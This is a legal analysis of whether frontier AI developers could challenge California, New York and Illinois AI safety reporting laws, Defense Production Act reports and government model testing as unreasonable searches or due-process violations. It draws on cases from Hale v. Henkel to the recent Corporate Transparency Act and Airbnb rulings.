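# Can AI Developers Challenge Frontier AI Reporting and Access Mandates as Unconstitutional Searches?

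## What rights can an AI developer invoke against government demands for information?

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches and seizures. It is best known from criminal cases, in which defendants try to keep evidence out of court, but businesses also invoke it against regulators who want to see their premises or records. Companies that train the most capable AI models, called frontier developers in recent statutes, now face such demands. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require these companies to publish safety documents and report dangerous incidents. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require reports from industry. Federal officials also test some models before their public release.

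A developer could argue that a government demand for information is an unreasonable search, or that it violates the separate guarantee of due process. Either way, the company would be asserting its own rights, so it doesn't matter whether an AI system could ever count as a legal person.

### What the Fourth Amendment forbids

The Fourth Amendment secures people in their "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. A judge may issue a warrant only on probable cause, backed by an oath, and the warrant must describe the place officers will search and the things they will seize. Because the Amendment bars only unreasonable searches, a company that proves a search took place wins only if the search was also unreasonable.

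Courts treat government conduct as a search if it meets either of two tests, both described in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Under the property test, the government searches when it gets information by physically intruding on a protected area, such as a home or an office. Under the privacy test, which goes back to the wiretapping case *Katz v. United States* (1967), it searches when it violates an expectation of privacy that a person really holds and that society accepts as reasonable.

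The most recent authority is *Chatrie v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on June 29, 2026. Police looking for a man who had robbed a Virginia credit union got a warrant for Google's records of which phones had been within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. The Court held that police conducted a search when they acquired the data, and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant made that search reasonable.

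Much of the opinion concerns how much a person's movements reveal about private life, which has little bearing on a company, but other parts are more useful to a developer. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that the Amendment applies whatever the quality or quantity of the information officials obtain, so a developer need not show that a demand was large. In a footnote, she also rejected the view that an order to produce documents can never be a search. That matters to a developer because most of what governments want from it would arrive as documents, without an officer entering its premises. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have dropped the privacy test and relied on property alone. That approach might suit a developer, because it can more easily claim ownership of its papers and model weights (the numbers learned in training that make a model work) than personal privacy.

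*Chatrie* also narrowed the third-party doctrine, the rule that a person usually loses Fourth Amendment protection for information given to someone else. The majority refused to apply the doctrine to phone location records. The ruling does not settle whether the doctrine covers a company's files on rented cloud servers.

The Fourth Amendment originally bound only the federal government. Courts now also enforce it against the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, which forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to a city housing inspection this way in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). An Illinois agency is therefore under the same Fourth Amendment limits as a federal department.

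### Companies hold the right in a weaker form

In 1905 a federal grand jury in New York was investigating the tobacco trade under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute. It ordered Hale, the secretary and treasurer of the MacAndrews & Forbes Company, to bring all the company's agreements and correspondence with six other firms, and every letter it had received from more than a dozen, going back to the company's founding. Hale refused, and a judge held him in contempt.

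In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a corporation cannot simply refuse to show its books, because the state created it and gave it special privileges under a charter, and the legislature keeps a right to find out how it has used them. But the Court also said that people who form a corporation do not give up the constitutional protections appropriate to such a body. It found the subpoena in that case "far too sweeping" and doubted that the company could have carried on business without the papers demanded.

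Hale still lost because he had refused to answer any question or produce anything, and the subpoena's breadth did not excuse that. The Court added that it was not condemning examinations of company books that an act of Congress had authorized. Because frontier AI mandates rest on statutes, *Hale* is more useful for showing that a developer has a Fourth Amendment right than for showing how far that right goes. Justice Harlan would have given corporations no Fourth Amendment protection because they are not part of "the people" whom the Amendment names, but the Court has not adopted his view.

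The U.S. Supreme Court addressed physical entry in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). See, an individual rather than a company, refused to let a fire inspector into his locked commercial warehouse without a warrant. He was convicted and given a suspended $100 fine. The Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three, holding that officials must use some warrant procedure to enter the non-public parts of business premises without consent.

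Justice White drew his reasoning from the law of subpoenas. An agency that subpoenas a company's books must make its demand limited, relevant and specific, a requirement that later cases call, in one version, the *Morton Salt* test. The company can also have a judge review the demand before being penalized for refusing. White saw no reason to give an inspector seeking entry more latitude than an agency demanding papers.

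He also made concessions that would help the government in an AI case. He accepted that officials may reasonably inspect businesses in many more situations than homes. The Court did not question licensing programs that require an inspection before a company markets a product, and it left challenges to those programs to be decided case by case. If Congress required developers to submit models for testing before release, government lawyers would surely quote that passage.

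The clearest modern statement that companies have Fourth Amendment rights comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *G. M. Leasing Corp. v. United States* (1977). Tax agents trying to collect from George Norman, a fugitive, concluded that G. M. Leasing was a front for his assets. They seized its luxury cars from streets and parking lots, then entered its office without a warrant and took its books and records. The Court unanimously upheld the seizure of the cars because it invaded nobody's privacy, but held that entering the office without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, even though it accepted a lower court's finding that the company was merely Norman's alter ego.

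In G. M. Leasing, Justice Blackmun wrote that officials may sometimes intrude on a business in ways the Fourth Amendment would prohibit in purely private life, because a business is special in nature and people set one up by choice. His example was a gun dealer, who accepts a federal license knowing that inspectors will come. That reasoning did not apply to G. M. Leasing because the agents had come to collect a tax, not to regulate the company's trade. A frontier developer has a weaker argument on this point because the new mandates are aimed at its trade, though unlike the gun dealer, it has not accepted a federal license.

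Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. The U.S. Supreme Court called the point settled in *Braswell v. United States* (1988), although Maclin observes in *Long Overdue* (2021) that the cases state the rule without directly holding it.

### Due process and vagueness

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. Procedural due process is the right to notice and a hearing before, or soon after, the government takes away a protected interest. *Hale* confirms that companies have this right too. A footnote in *G. M. Leasing* restates the rule that tax collectors may seize property first if the taxpayer gets an adequate hearing afterwards. For a developer, the harder problem may be identifying a protected interest. A fine plainly takes property, but it is much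 less clear that a company has a protected interest in releasing a model by a certain date. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) rates the due-process concerns as negligible for rules that would require a developer to get government approval, but still advises regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to, and from when.

A law violates due process if it is so vague that people cannot tell what it requires of them. A developer might raise this objection to the Illinois statute, which requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer might argue that its engineers cannot know whether the 72 hours start with a strange log entry or with the finished investigation. This argument is probably weak, because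 phrases like "reasonable belief" are common in American law and courts seldom find them too vague. However, it does not require the developer to prove a search.

### Getting into court

A company can sue first, asking a judge for an injunction, an order forbidding officials to enforce the demand. Barlow's, a business subject to federal workplace-safety inspections, did this when the governing statute authorized inspections without a warrant, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in its favor in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978).

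The alternative is to refuse and raise the Constitution as a defense when the government tries to enforce the demand. This worked for See, but Hale ended up in a marshal's custody. For a frontier developer, the immediate risk is usually financial. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Illinois law carries civil penalties and gives private parties no right to sue, so the state would bring the case. How far a company must be able to contest a demand before it faces punishment (precompliance review) is a separate question.

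A developer can comply and sue afterwards, but that helps less when the dispute is about information. G. M. Leasing recovered its records, and the government destroyed its photocopies of them. However, officials who have read a safety report will still know what it says, whatever a court orders.

Challenges also differ in how much of the law they attack. In a facial challenge, a party claims that a law is invalid as written, whatever the facts of its use. In an as-applied challenge, the claim is that the law is invalid as used against a particular party. In Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc., the company attacked the inspection power itself, and the trial court held that the statute was unconstitutional in authorizing warrantless inspections. In See v. City of Seattle, the defendant objected to the city's fire code only to the extent that it allowed a warrantless inspection of his warehouse.

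Facial challenges offer broader relief than as-applied challenges but are harder to win, because the government can answer with examples of lawful use. A company may still have to bring one if it sues before the law is applied to it. A developer that sued today over the Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, would have no actual audit to challenge. Judges can also avoid choosing between the two kinds of challenge. In *G. M. Leasing*, the Court read the tax statute as silent on entering private premises, so the company won its point and the statute survived.

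### Four forms of demand

The older cases are about inspectors at doors and subpoenas for papers. Many of the AI mandates resemble neither, so it helps to sort them by what the developer has to do:

- File a report. The developer writes up facts about itself and sends them to an agency.
- Publish a document. The developer posts something that anyone can read.
- Produce records on request. An official calls for papers that the developer already holds, as the grand jury did in *Hale*.
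- Give access to a system or site. Someone from outside looks for themselves, as the Seattle fire inspector wanted to.

The search argument tends to get stronger further down the list, because the developer has less control over what the outsider learns. A company can choose the wording of its own report but not what a tester finds in an unreleased model.

The content of a demand matters as well as its form. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, studied rules that would make cloud companies report on customers who train large models. Lu argues that the government can require objective figures, such as the processing power used or the length of training, but that compelled access to customers' data may be an unconstitutional search. By the same logic, a short report full of trade secrets could intrude on a developer more than a supervised visit would.

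The federal government has so far used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers file reports. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required them from developers of large models. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025 but left the statute in place. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires both publication and filing. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four duties: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before offering a new model, sending risk assessments to the state, and reporting critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks and incident reports from January 1, 2027.

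Illinois goes further. Its SB 315 requires filings from January 1, 2027. It also requires a safety framework and independent audits from January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers will have to give a private auditor access for those audits. Federal testing before release is the most direct form of access, though as of December 2026 the government calls it voluntary.

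## Why do courts usually uphold reporting duties imposed on companies?

Courts are more likely to uphold a duty to file a report, which leaves the company much of the control over what officials learn, than any other demand a frontier developer may face. The government won all four of the leading cases, which concerned newspaper payrolls, salt producers, cash transactions and shell companies. A court would probably apply the same reasoning to AI developers, but the two most recent cases involved far less sensitive information than the results of a model's safety tests.

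### Subpoenas and the *Morton Salt* test

In the 1940s, the federal Wage and Hour Division subpoenaed payroll records from some newspaper publishers to check whether they were obeying the Fair Labor Standards Act, the law on minimum wages and overtime. It also subpoenaed papers that would help show whether the Act covered the publishers at all. The publishers refused, arguing that officials had to establish that the Act covered them before demanding the records.

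In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Division's subpoenas. Justice Rutledge noted that no officer had entered the publishers' offices or tried to seize anything. At most, he wrote, the subpoenas amounted to a "constructive" search, meaning a search only by analogy. An agency issuing such a subpoena needs no warrant and no evidence that the company has broken the law. It must have a purpose that Congress authorized, request relevant documents, and describe them clearly enough. Rutledge also stressed that the publishers could object before a judge and did not have to submit to an unreasonable demand.

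*United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) extended this reasoning from papers a company already holds to reports it has to write. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered a group of salt producers to stop fixing prices. An appeals court enforced the order and told the producers to report on how they were complying. They filed the reports, but the Commission then demanded more, in much greater detail, and Morton Salt and another producer refused.

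The Court ruled for the Commission. Justice Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which may investigate because it suspects a violation or merely because it wants assurance that there is none. He added that companies cannot claim the same privacy as individuals. A demand for corporate information is reasonable if the inquiry is "within the authority of the agency", the demand is "not too indefinite" and the information is "reasonably relevant".

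Those three conditions make up the *Morton Salt* test. The agency must identify a law that authorizes its request, and the company must be able to tell what would satisfy that request. The information must also be related to the subject of the inquiry, which is easy to show. The government doesn't have to prove that it chose the least intrusive way to get the information.

Jackson acknowledged that an investigation could be so sweeping, and so unrelated to its proper subject, that it would exceed the agency's power. But he also wrote that courts may expect a company to ask the agency for reasonable terms first, which the salt producers had not done. A developer that thinks a question goes too far should therefore object to the agency before it sues.

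### Bank reports

Treasury regulations under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to report cash transactions over $10,000. Each report had to describe the transaction and give the customer's name, address, occupation and social security number. The plaintiffs who challenged the law included a bank, the California Bankers Association and several customers, and a lower court blocked the requirement to report domestic transactions.

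In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a requirement that banks report large cash transactions. Justice Rehnquist reasoned that a bank is a party to its customers' transactions, so it already had much of the information or would have collected it for its own purposes. The bank had to ask for the rest only because the government wanted it, but the questions were clear and limited, and Congress had a plausible reason to think that criminals misused such transactions.

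Sauer, McArthur and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, a Justice Department filing in a later case, emphasize that the Court judged the regulations Treasury had issued and declined to assess the statute's broad language. A court that followed this approach in an AI case would review the specific information an agency required developers to report. A developer would struggle to challenge a broadly worded statute before an agency had used it.

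The same approach limits how far the government can rely on *Shultz*. Two of the six justices in the majority, Powell and Blackmun, wrote separately that a "significant extension" of the reporting requirements would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions". Without them, the ruling would have had only four of nine votes. *Brief of Amici Curiae Small Business Association of Michigan* (van Stempvoort, Portinga and Rauh-Bieri, 2026), filed for two business groups that oppose broad reporting duties, quotes their opinion.

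However, Powell was worried about individuals. He wrote that financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs. A model's safety test results reveal nothing of that kind, so his opinion is less useful to a developer than to a bank customer. Even bank customers gained little from it. In *Shultz* the Court held that they lacked standing, the right to bring the claim, and two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, it rejected a depositor's claim under the third-party doctrine.

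### The Corporate Transparency Act

The most important recent ruling is *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (Brasher, 2025). On December 16, 2025, a three-judge panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, upheld the Corporate Transparency Act as "a uniform and limited reporting requirement".

Most US states let people form a company without naming its owners, and criminals have used such companies to launder money. The Act required companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who exercised substantial control over them, who held at least 25 percent of them, and who had filed the papers to create them. For each person, the company had to provide a full legal name, date of birth, address and identity document, and it had 30 days to report any change. Banks, nonprofits, businesses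 with more than 20 employees and over $5 million in yearly sales, and many others were exempt. The burden therefore fell mainly on small companies, whereas the frontier AI laws apply to the largest.

National Small Business United, an association representing more than 65,000 businesses, sued along with Isaac Winkles, who manages property in Alabama. A trial judge ruled for them because he thought Congress had no power to pass the Act, and he did not decide their Fourth Amendment claim. The Eleventh Circuit held that Congress did have that power, so it had to decide whether the reporting requirement was an unreasonable search. The challengers argued that it was, because the Act let officials search for general law enforcement purposes without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing.

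Brasher relied mainly on *Shultz*. He found the ownership reports no more detailed than the bank reports. That is hard to dispute, because both had to include a few facts identifying a person, and the bank reports also had to describe a transaction. He also gave weight to the fact that every company that met the definition had the same duty and no official had discretion to single one out. Finally, he found that the Act met all the *Morton Salt* conditions, as *Shultz* had quoted them.

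The Act's confidentiality rules also counted in its favor. FinCEN could share the reports only with certain kinds of agencies, on request and in specified circumstances. The Treasury Secretary had to guard against breaches, and the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, had to check periodically that Treasury was using the data properly. But Brasher discussed these rules only after concluding that the Act was valid under *Shultz*, and the *Morton Salt* test has no confidentiality requirement, so the rules seem to be supporting evidence rather than a condition. His opinion leaves open whether he would have upheld the same reporting duty without them.

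The challengers made their task harder by bringing a facial challenge. To win, they had to show that the Act had no valid applications or lacked a "plainly legitimate sweep". Showing that one company had unusually sensitive ownership arrangements would not be enough to strike down the Act for everyone. After Treasury narrowed the duty to foreign companies and their foreign owners, Sauer and colleagues argued that foreigners outside the United States have no Fourth Amendment rights, and that this alone defeated the facial challenge.

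Brasher did not decide whether a compulsory report is a search at all. Van Stempvoort and colleagues treat it as settled that it is, quoting a statement in *Morton Salt* that the Fourth Amendment extends to "the orderly taking under compulsion of process". The Justice Department assumed so for the sake of argument. Even if it is a search, a developer would still have to show that the mandate fails the *Morton Salt* test.

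### Arguments against the ruling

Nine months before the Eleventh Circuit ruled, a federal judge in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion. Judge Robert Jonker held that the ownership reports were an unreasonable search and objected that they covered very small businesses indiscriminately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Beneficial Ownership Reports Deemed Unreasonable Search by Judge* (2025). He called the program a "grab-everything collection of suspicionless data". Brasher's opinion does not discuss that decision. A developer could cite it, but Jonker's objection to indiscriminate collection is an awkward fit for a law that covers a handful of very large AI companies.

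Van Stempvoort and colleagues, whose clients won the Michigan case, offer several reasons to read *Shultz* narrowly, the best of which concerns purpose. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down police drug checkpoints because their main aim was to detect ordinary crime, even though officers had no discretion over which cars to stop. They argue that uniform treatment should not have saved the Act either, because Congress wanted ownership data chiefly to help investigators.

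This is a serious objection to Brasher's reasoning, although the bank reports in *Shultz* were also meant to help criminal investigators. The objection would help a developer less, because lawmakers can say they want safety reports to prevent accidents and misuse, which makes the demand look like ordinary regulation. It would be stronger if officials began using the reports to build criminal cases against developers.

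The same lawyers argue that *Shultz* covered only suspicious transactions. But a $10,000 cash transaction, though unusual, isn't necessarily suspicious, and under *Morton Salt* an agency can ask questions without any suspicion. The lawyers also note that banks were already heavily regulated and had filed similar reports for decades. Frontier developers have no such history, so this could be a fairly strong argument for them. The government would cite the Eleventh Circuit, which applied *Shultz* to companies in almost every industry.

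The publishers in *Oklahoma Press* could take their objections to a judge before handing anything over. Van Stempvoort and colleagues argue that companies should have had the same chance here, citing *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about hotel guest registers. Brasher did not address precompliance review. A possible answer is that a company can read a standing reporting law and sue well before its first deadline, whereas a hotel clerk facing a police officer has to decide on the spot. That answer works less well for a report due within hours of an unexpected event.

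### What remains of the case

American companies no longer have to file ownership reports. Treasury exempted them in March 2025, before the Eleventh Circuit ruled, but the parties agreed that the dispute was still live because the exemption was interim. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information US persons had filed. Sauer and colleagues cite Treasury estimates that about 28,000 foreign companies will still have to report in the first year, and that yearly costs will fall from about $9 billion to about $22 million.

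On October 5, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case and a second challenge to the Act, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026). In the second challenge, Texas Top Cop Shop and others had asked the Supreme Court to step in before the Fifth Circuit reached a judgment. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent. When the Justice Department filed its brief that August, the Eleventh Circuit was the only federal appeals court to have decided whether the Act violates the Fourth Amendment.

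Brasher's opinion therefore binds federal trial judges in three states, but not those in California, New York or Illinois, who may find it persuasive but are free to prefer Jonker's view of how far *Shultz* goes. They must still follow *Morton Salt* and *Shultz*.

### How a report on a frontier model compares

These cases suggest which features make a reporting duty reasonable. A report on a frontier model would have some of these features fully and others only in part.

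| Feature | Bank and ownership reports | Report on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| A law authorizes the questions | Yes | Usually, though critics dispute it for some federal demands |
| The content is clear and narrow | Names, addresses, identity numbers, details of a cash transaction | True of facts such as computing power, much less true of test results and risk assessments |
| The answers relate to a problem lawmakers identified | Money laundering and other financial crime | Severe harm from advanced AI |
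| Every covered company gets the same questions | Yes | Yes for a standard form, no if officials write questions for one developer |
| The law limits who sees the answers | Yes for ownership reports | Varies, and some documents go to the public |
| No official enters the premises | Yes | Yes |

The first three rows roughly match the *Morton Salt* test, so a developer has a stronger complaint if its report lacks one of those three features than if it lacks one of the others.

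Frontier AI reports differ from ownership reports most in their content. An ownership report contains a few facts about each person, most of which appear on an identity card. President Biden's 2023 order asked developers for the results of their safety tests and the measures they took to protect model weights. The safety reports that developers already publish about new models can exceed a hundred pages, and the unpublished material behind them is more sensitive. Competitors could learn from it how a company trains and tests its models, and attackers could learn which safeguards fail. Brasher set aside the precedents that the challengers had cited because they involved "an array of detailed and sensitive information". A developer would argue that those precedents apply to its report.

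The government would have a good reply in *Morton Salt*, where the Court approved the Commission's demand for highly detailed reports about how salt producers ran their business. The Court measured the demand against the purpose of the inquiry and set no fixed limit on detail. Few things would be more relevant to a legislature worried about dangerous models than the results of safety tests. A developer could distinguish the case on the ground that the salt producers were already under an order to stop breaking the law, but the test, as Jackson stated it, does not depend on past wrongdoing.

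A developer has a stronger challenge if it has to produce new information. In *Shultz*, Rehnquist relied partly on the fact that banks already had most of what Treasury wanted. They had to gather only a customer's basic details for the government. A developer that has tested whether its model could help with biological weapons also already has the results. If a reporting form required it to design and run new experiments, the demand would go well beyond anything in *Shultz*. A court could still uphold it, but would have to justify it on other grounds, perhaps as a safety rule for the product.

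A uniform reporting requirement may also leave officials some discretion. A statute can give every developer the same form while letting officials send follow-up questions, as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposed rule on large models would have done. Once officials choose what to ask a particular company, Brasher's point about discretion no longer supports the demand, and the government has to defend each question under *Morton Salt*. The reports on dangerous incidents that state laws require are closer to the bank reports, since a defined event triggers the duty and no official picks the company.

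Duties to publish fit the pattern least well, because they make information public rather than keep it confidential, but that probably doesn't make them unconstitutional searches. To show how common federal reporting duties are, Brasher listed the filings that political committees and lobbyists must make, many of which are public. He was discussing Congress's power over commerce, so the list isn't a Fourth Amendment ruling, but a court would be reluctant to adopt a theory that put all those filings in doubt. A developer forced to publish a trade secret could more naturally complain that it lost property than that it was searched.

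A developer would usually do better to challenge a single demand than the whole duty to report. Suppose an agency investigating a security breach asked for the company's complete training code. The developer could argue that most of the code has nothing to do with the breach, and the agency would have to explain why it does. If the agency asked for the model weights, the developer could also argue that the demand goes beyond reporting, because the government would receive the model itself.

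## When have companies defeated demands for their records or data?

Since 2015, companies have defeated several demands for their records, usually because the law punished a refusal before the company could take its objections to a judge or another neutral official. Lawmakers can often fix that defect and still demand the records. In a few cases, judges also objected to how much data the government wanted or doubted that it needed the data. Those rulings would help a frontier developer more, but they carry less authority.

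### Hotel registers

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name and address, vehicle, length of stay, room rate and method of payment, and keep the information for 90 days. Any city police officer could ask to see it. Anyone who refused committed a minor crime and risked a $1,000 fine and as much as six months in jail. In 2003 a group of motel operators and a lodging association sued. They accepted the duty to keep the records and objected only to showing them to police on demand.

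In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (Sotomayor, 2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the inspection provision. The majority assumed that these were administrative searches, which check compliance with regulations rather than gather evidence of crime. Such a search can be reasonable without a warrant. But unless the company consents or there is an emergency, it must have an opportunity to contest the demand and have a neutral decision-maker review it before facing punishment for refusing. Los Angeles gave hotels no opportunity for this precompliance review.

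An officer could immediately arrest a hotel owner who refused a demand. Justice Sotomayor pointed out that police could search a hotel ten times a day for three months and find nothing, and the owner would still risk arrest by refusing the next demand. She saw an "intolerable risk" that officers would exceed the law's limits or use inspections to harass hotels and their guests.

The city could fix this easily, because review is required only if a hotel objects. An officer in the field can fill in a subpoena himself, without probable cause to believe the hotel broke a rule, and the hotel can then ask a neutral official to cancel it. That official can be an administrative law judge, who hears disputes within an agency. If the officer suspects that someone will alter the register, he can guard it until the hearing. Sotomayor expected few objections, because the grounds for canceling a subpoena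 are limited. A legislature that wanted a developer's safety records could copy this procedure and give up very little.

Judicial review does sometimes block an inspection. In a 2025 immigration case, a federal judge in Texas denied officials an administrative warrant to inspect a worksite because their request was too broad and open-ended, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant* (2025).

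*Patel* also made facial challenges easier to bring. Los Angeles argued that nobody could show its ordinance to be invalid in every case, because police would sometimes have a warrant, the hotel's consent or an emergency. Sotomayor excluded those cases because police could search without the ordinance. A developer challenging a law as written could likewise exclude cases where other developers cooperate. However, Sotomayor also noted that a facial claim is unlikely to succeed if it is unclear what the statute lets officials do, which could be a problem for anyone who challenges a new AI law before officials or courts have interpreted it.

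### A state's power to examine company records

A century-old Texas statute lets the state attorney general inspect the records of any company registered to do business there. Managers must permit the inspection "immediately". A manager who refuses can go to jail for up to 180 days, and the company can lose its right to operate in Texas.

In March 2024 Attorney General Ken Paxton used this power to investigate Spirit AeroSystems, which makes fuselages for the Boeing 737. He had announced that he was looking into manufacturing defects, but he asked for records of the company's diversity initiatives and pay plans as well as records of how it built and inspected fuselages. Spirit's position resembled a frontier developer's more than a motel owner's does, because a state official was investigating the safety of a complicated product and wanted its maker's internal documents.

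Spirit sued, and a trial judge ordered Paxton not to enforce his requests against it. In *Spirit Aerosystems v. Paxton* (Higginson, 2025), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed that the statute as written violated the Fourth Amendment under *Patel*, but it vacated the order. Less than a month earlier, while the appeal was pending, the Texas Supreme Court had held in a case about the nonprofit Annunciation House that "immediately" could not be taken literally and that a company could ask a court for protection before the deadline. Federal judges must accept a state supreme court's reading of state law, so the statute no longer had the defect. The same thing could happen to a developer that won against a state AI law.

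Judge Higginson's answers to Paxton's arguments may still matter after the injunction ends. Paxton said he almost always gave companies weeks to respond. Higginson replied that Paxton could withdraw that extra time whenever he liked. Paxton had given Annunciation House a single day, which he called "a matter of grace", and when it went to court he sought to revoke its registration to do business.

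Paxton also argued that companies got their review when the state went to court to punish them. Higginson disagreed, because a company that loses a penalty case suffers the penalty without another chance to comply. Where a state enforces a demand by suing for fines, as Illinois would under its frontier law, a developer could cite Higginson to argue that review during the suit comes too late. The state would answer that Texas had threatened jail and the loss of a business, and that the panel didn't need Higginson's reasoning to vacate an injunction.

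### Monthly reports on Airbnb rentals

Hotels and Spirit had to show officials papers they already held. In 2018 New York City went further and ordered Airbnb and similar platforms to send monthly reports to the Mayor's Office of Special Enforcement. For each short-term rental in the city, the platform had to give the address, the host's name and contact details, the number of days rented, the fees, and details of the account that received the rent. The city wanted to find hosts breaking a state law against renting out most apartments for less than 30 days.

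A platform that left out a listing faced a penalty of up to $1,500 or the year's fees from that listing, whichever was greater. The judge calculated that Airbnb could have owed more than $1 billion for refusing to report in 2016 under the city's first interpretation of the ordinance. The city then adopted a milder interpretation.

In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* (Engelmayer, 2019), a federal trial judge in New York blocked a city ordinance requiring home-rental platforms to submit reports about their hosts before it took effect. Judge Engelmayer had "little difficulty" in concluding that the reports were a search or seizure, even though no official would enter the platforms' offices and the demand came from a city council. When the city objected that most of the data concerned hosts, he answered that the platforms had their own reasons to keep it private, because competitors could exploit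 it and customers expected discretion. A developer could make a similar argument about unpublished test results.

Engelmayer then asked whether the search was reasonable. Two facts favored the city. Nobody would enter the premises, and the ordinance specified the data precisely, so officials had no discretion over what to demand. Engelmayer found these facts insufficient, though similar ones later helped the Treasury defend the Corporate Transparency Act. He called the scale of the demand "breathtaking". It would have covered more than 700,000 Airbnb bookings in 2016 alone, it had no end date, and it applied whether or not anyone suspected a host of breaking the law. The city could pass the data to criminal investigators, and some of it might have become public.

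The city said the reports would make enforcement easier. Engelmayer was not persuaded, because officials had sent the two platforms that sued only 15 targeted subpoenas and could not show that this method had failed. He also compared each monthly report to a subpoena, which a platform can contest in court before it has to comply, and thought platforms should be able to contest each report too.

This is the most useful decision for a developer that objects to the volume of a demand, but it has serious limits. Engelmayer issued a preliminary injunction after finding, on an early record, that the platforms were likely to win. His ruling doesn't bind other judges, and his emphasis on suspicion is hard to reconcile with the *Morton Salt* test, which doesn't require suspicion.

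The facts also differ. New York wanted the platforms' files to catch other people, while a safety report is about the developer's own product. Even the largest developers release only a few major models a year, so their reports would be far fewer than the platforms' 700,000 bookings. The comparison would be much closer if a law required developers to hand over their users' conversations every month.

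Airbnb won a similar case in New Orleans in September 2025. A 2024 ordinance required platforms to file monthly booking reports that included each listing's web address, the dates rented, the rent, and the taxes and fees collected. Judge Jay Zainey gave Airbnb summary judgment, a final win without a trial, on its claim that these reports were an unreasonable search. Williams (2025), in *City of New Orleans Scores Decisive Victory Against Short-Term Rental Operators*, explains that Zainey recognized Airbnb's privacy interest in everything except the codes showing that a rental was eligible. Williams's list of the required data does not include hosts' names, so Airbnb's win largely concerned ordinary commercial data.

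Zainey objected to the procedure because Airbnb could be penalized without first being able to "contest the administrative search by the City before a neutral officer," as the Louisiana Law Blog quotes him. New Orleans could therefore try again with a procedure that allowed such a challenge. He also upheld a separate duty to check each rental through the city's own system, because the hosts and the platform already had to give the city that data.

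Airbnb and the property owners who sued with it lost their other ten claims, and City of New Orleans (2025) called the outcome "a significant victory". Airbnb and the owners appealed those losses, but the Fifth Circuit ruled against them in August 2026 in *Bodin v. New Orleans City* (Graves, 2026). The appeal did not cover the reporting claim that Airbnb had won, so Airbnb's win still stands, but only as a trial judge's decision.

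### Does precompliance review apply to written reports?

Both Airbnb judges thought so, but the U.S. Supreme Court has not decided the question. The best argument for their view is that the Court took its rule in *Patel* from subpoena law, where a company also sends in its papers without anyone entering the building. If a city must allow objections when it subpoenas a month's records, it would be odd to let it avoid them by passing an ordinance that demands the same records every month.

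The government has good answers to *Patel*. The danger in that case was that a Los Angeles police officer might pick on a particular hotel, but officials can't use a report that every company must file on the same day to single one out. *Patel* also left in place *Shultz*, the 1974 decision upholding bank reporting requirements.

New York also argued that the platforms' own lawsuit, filed before the first report was due, gave them all the review they needed. Engelmayer rejected this argument because the lawsuit could test only the ordinance as written. A platform might later object to a particular month's report, or have an objection specific to its own business, and the ordinance provided no way to raise either objection before the deadline. In the Texas case, Higginson left open whether an ordinary suit for an injunction would be enough.

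If the ordinary right to sue counts as precompliance review, most standing reporting laws satisfy *Patel*, but if each law must provide its own forum, as Engelmayer's reasoning suggests, many long-accepted reporting duties could be invalid. Higher courts would probably be reluctant to go that far. They might still require a special procedure where a lawsuit is no practical help, such as when an official sends one developer questions and wants answers the next day.

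### Constant tracking of charter boats

In 2020 federal fisheries officials issued a rule for charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico. These boats typically take six to eight passengers fishing or sightseeing. Owners had to install a device that reported the boat's position at least once an hour, day and night, even when they used the boat for their own recreation. The device cost $3,000, plus $40 to $75 a month, and a typical owner made about $26,000 a year.

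The captains won in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (Elrod, 2023). The Fifth Circuit set the rule aside because Congress had not authorized the tracking and the agency had not justified it. Owners already had to declare each trip and report their catch, and when the judges asked for an example of an inaccurate trip report, the government's lawyer could not give one. Judge Elrod wrote in her introduction that the rule "very likely violated the Fourth Amendment", but explained in a footnote that the court was not deciding that question.

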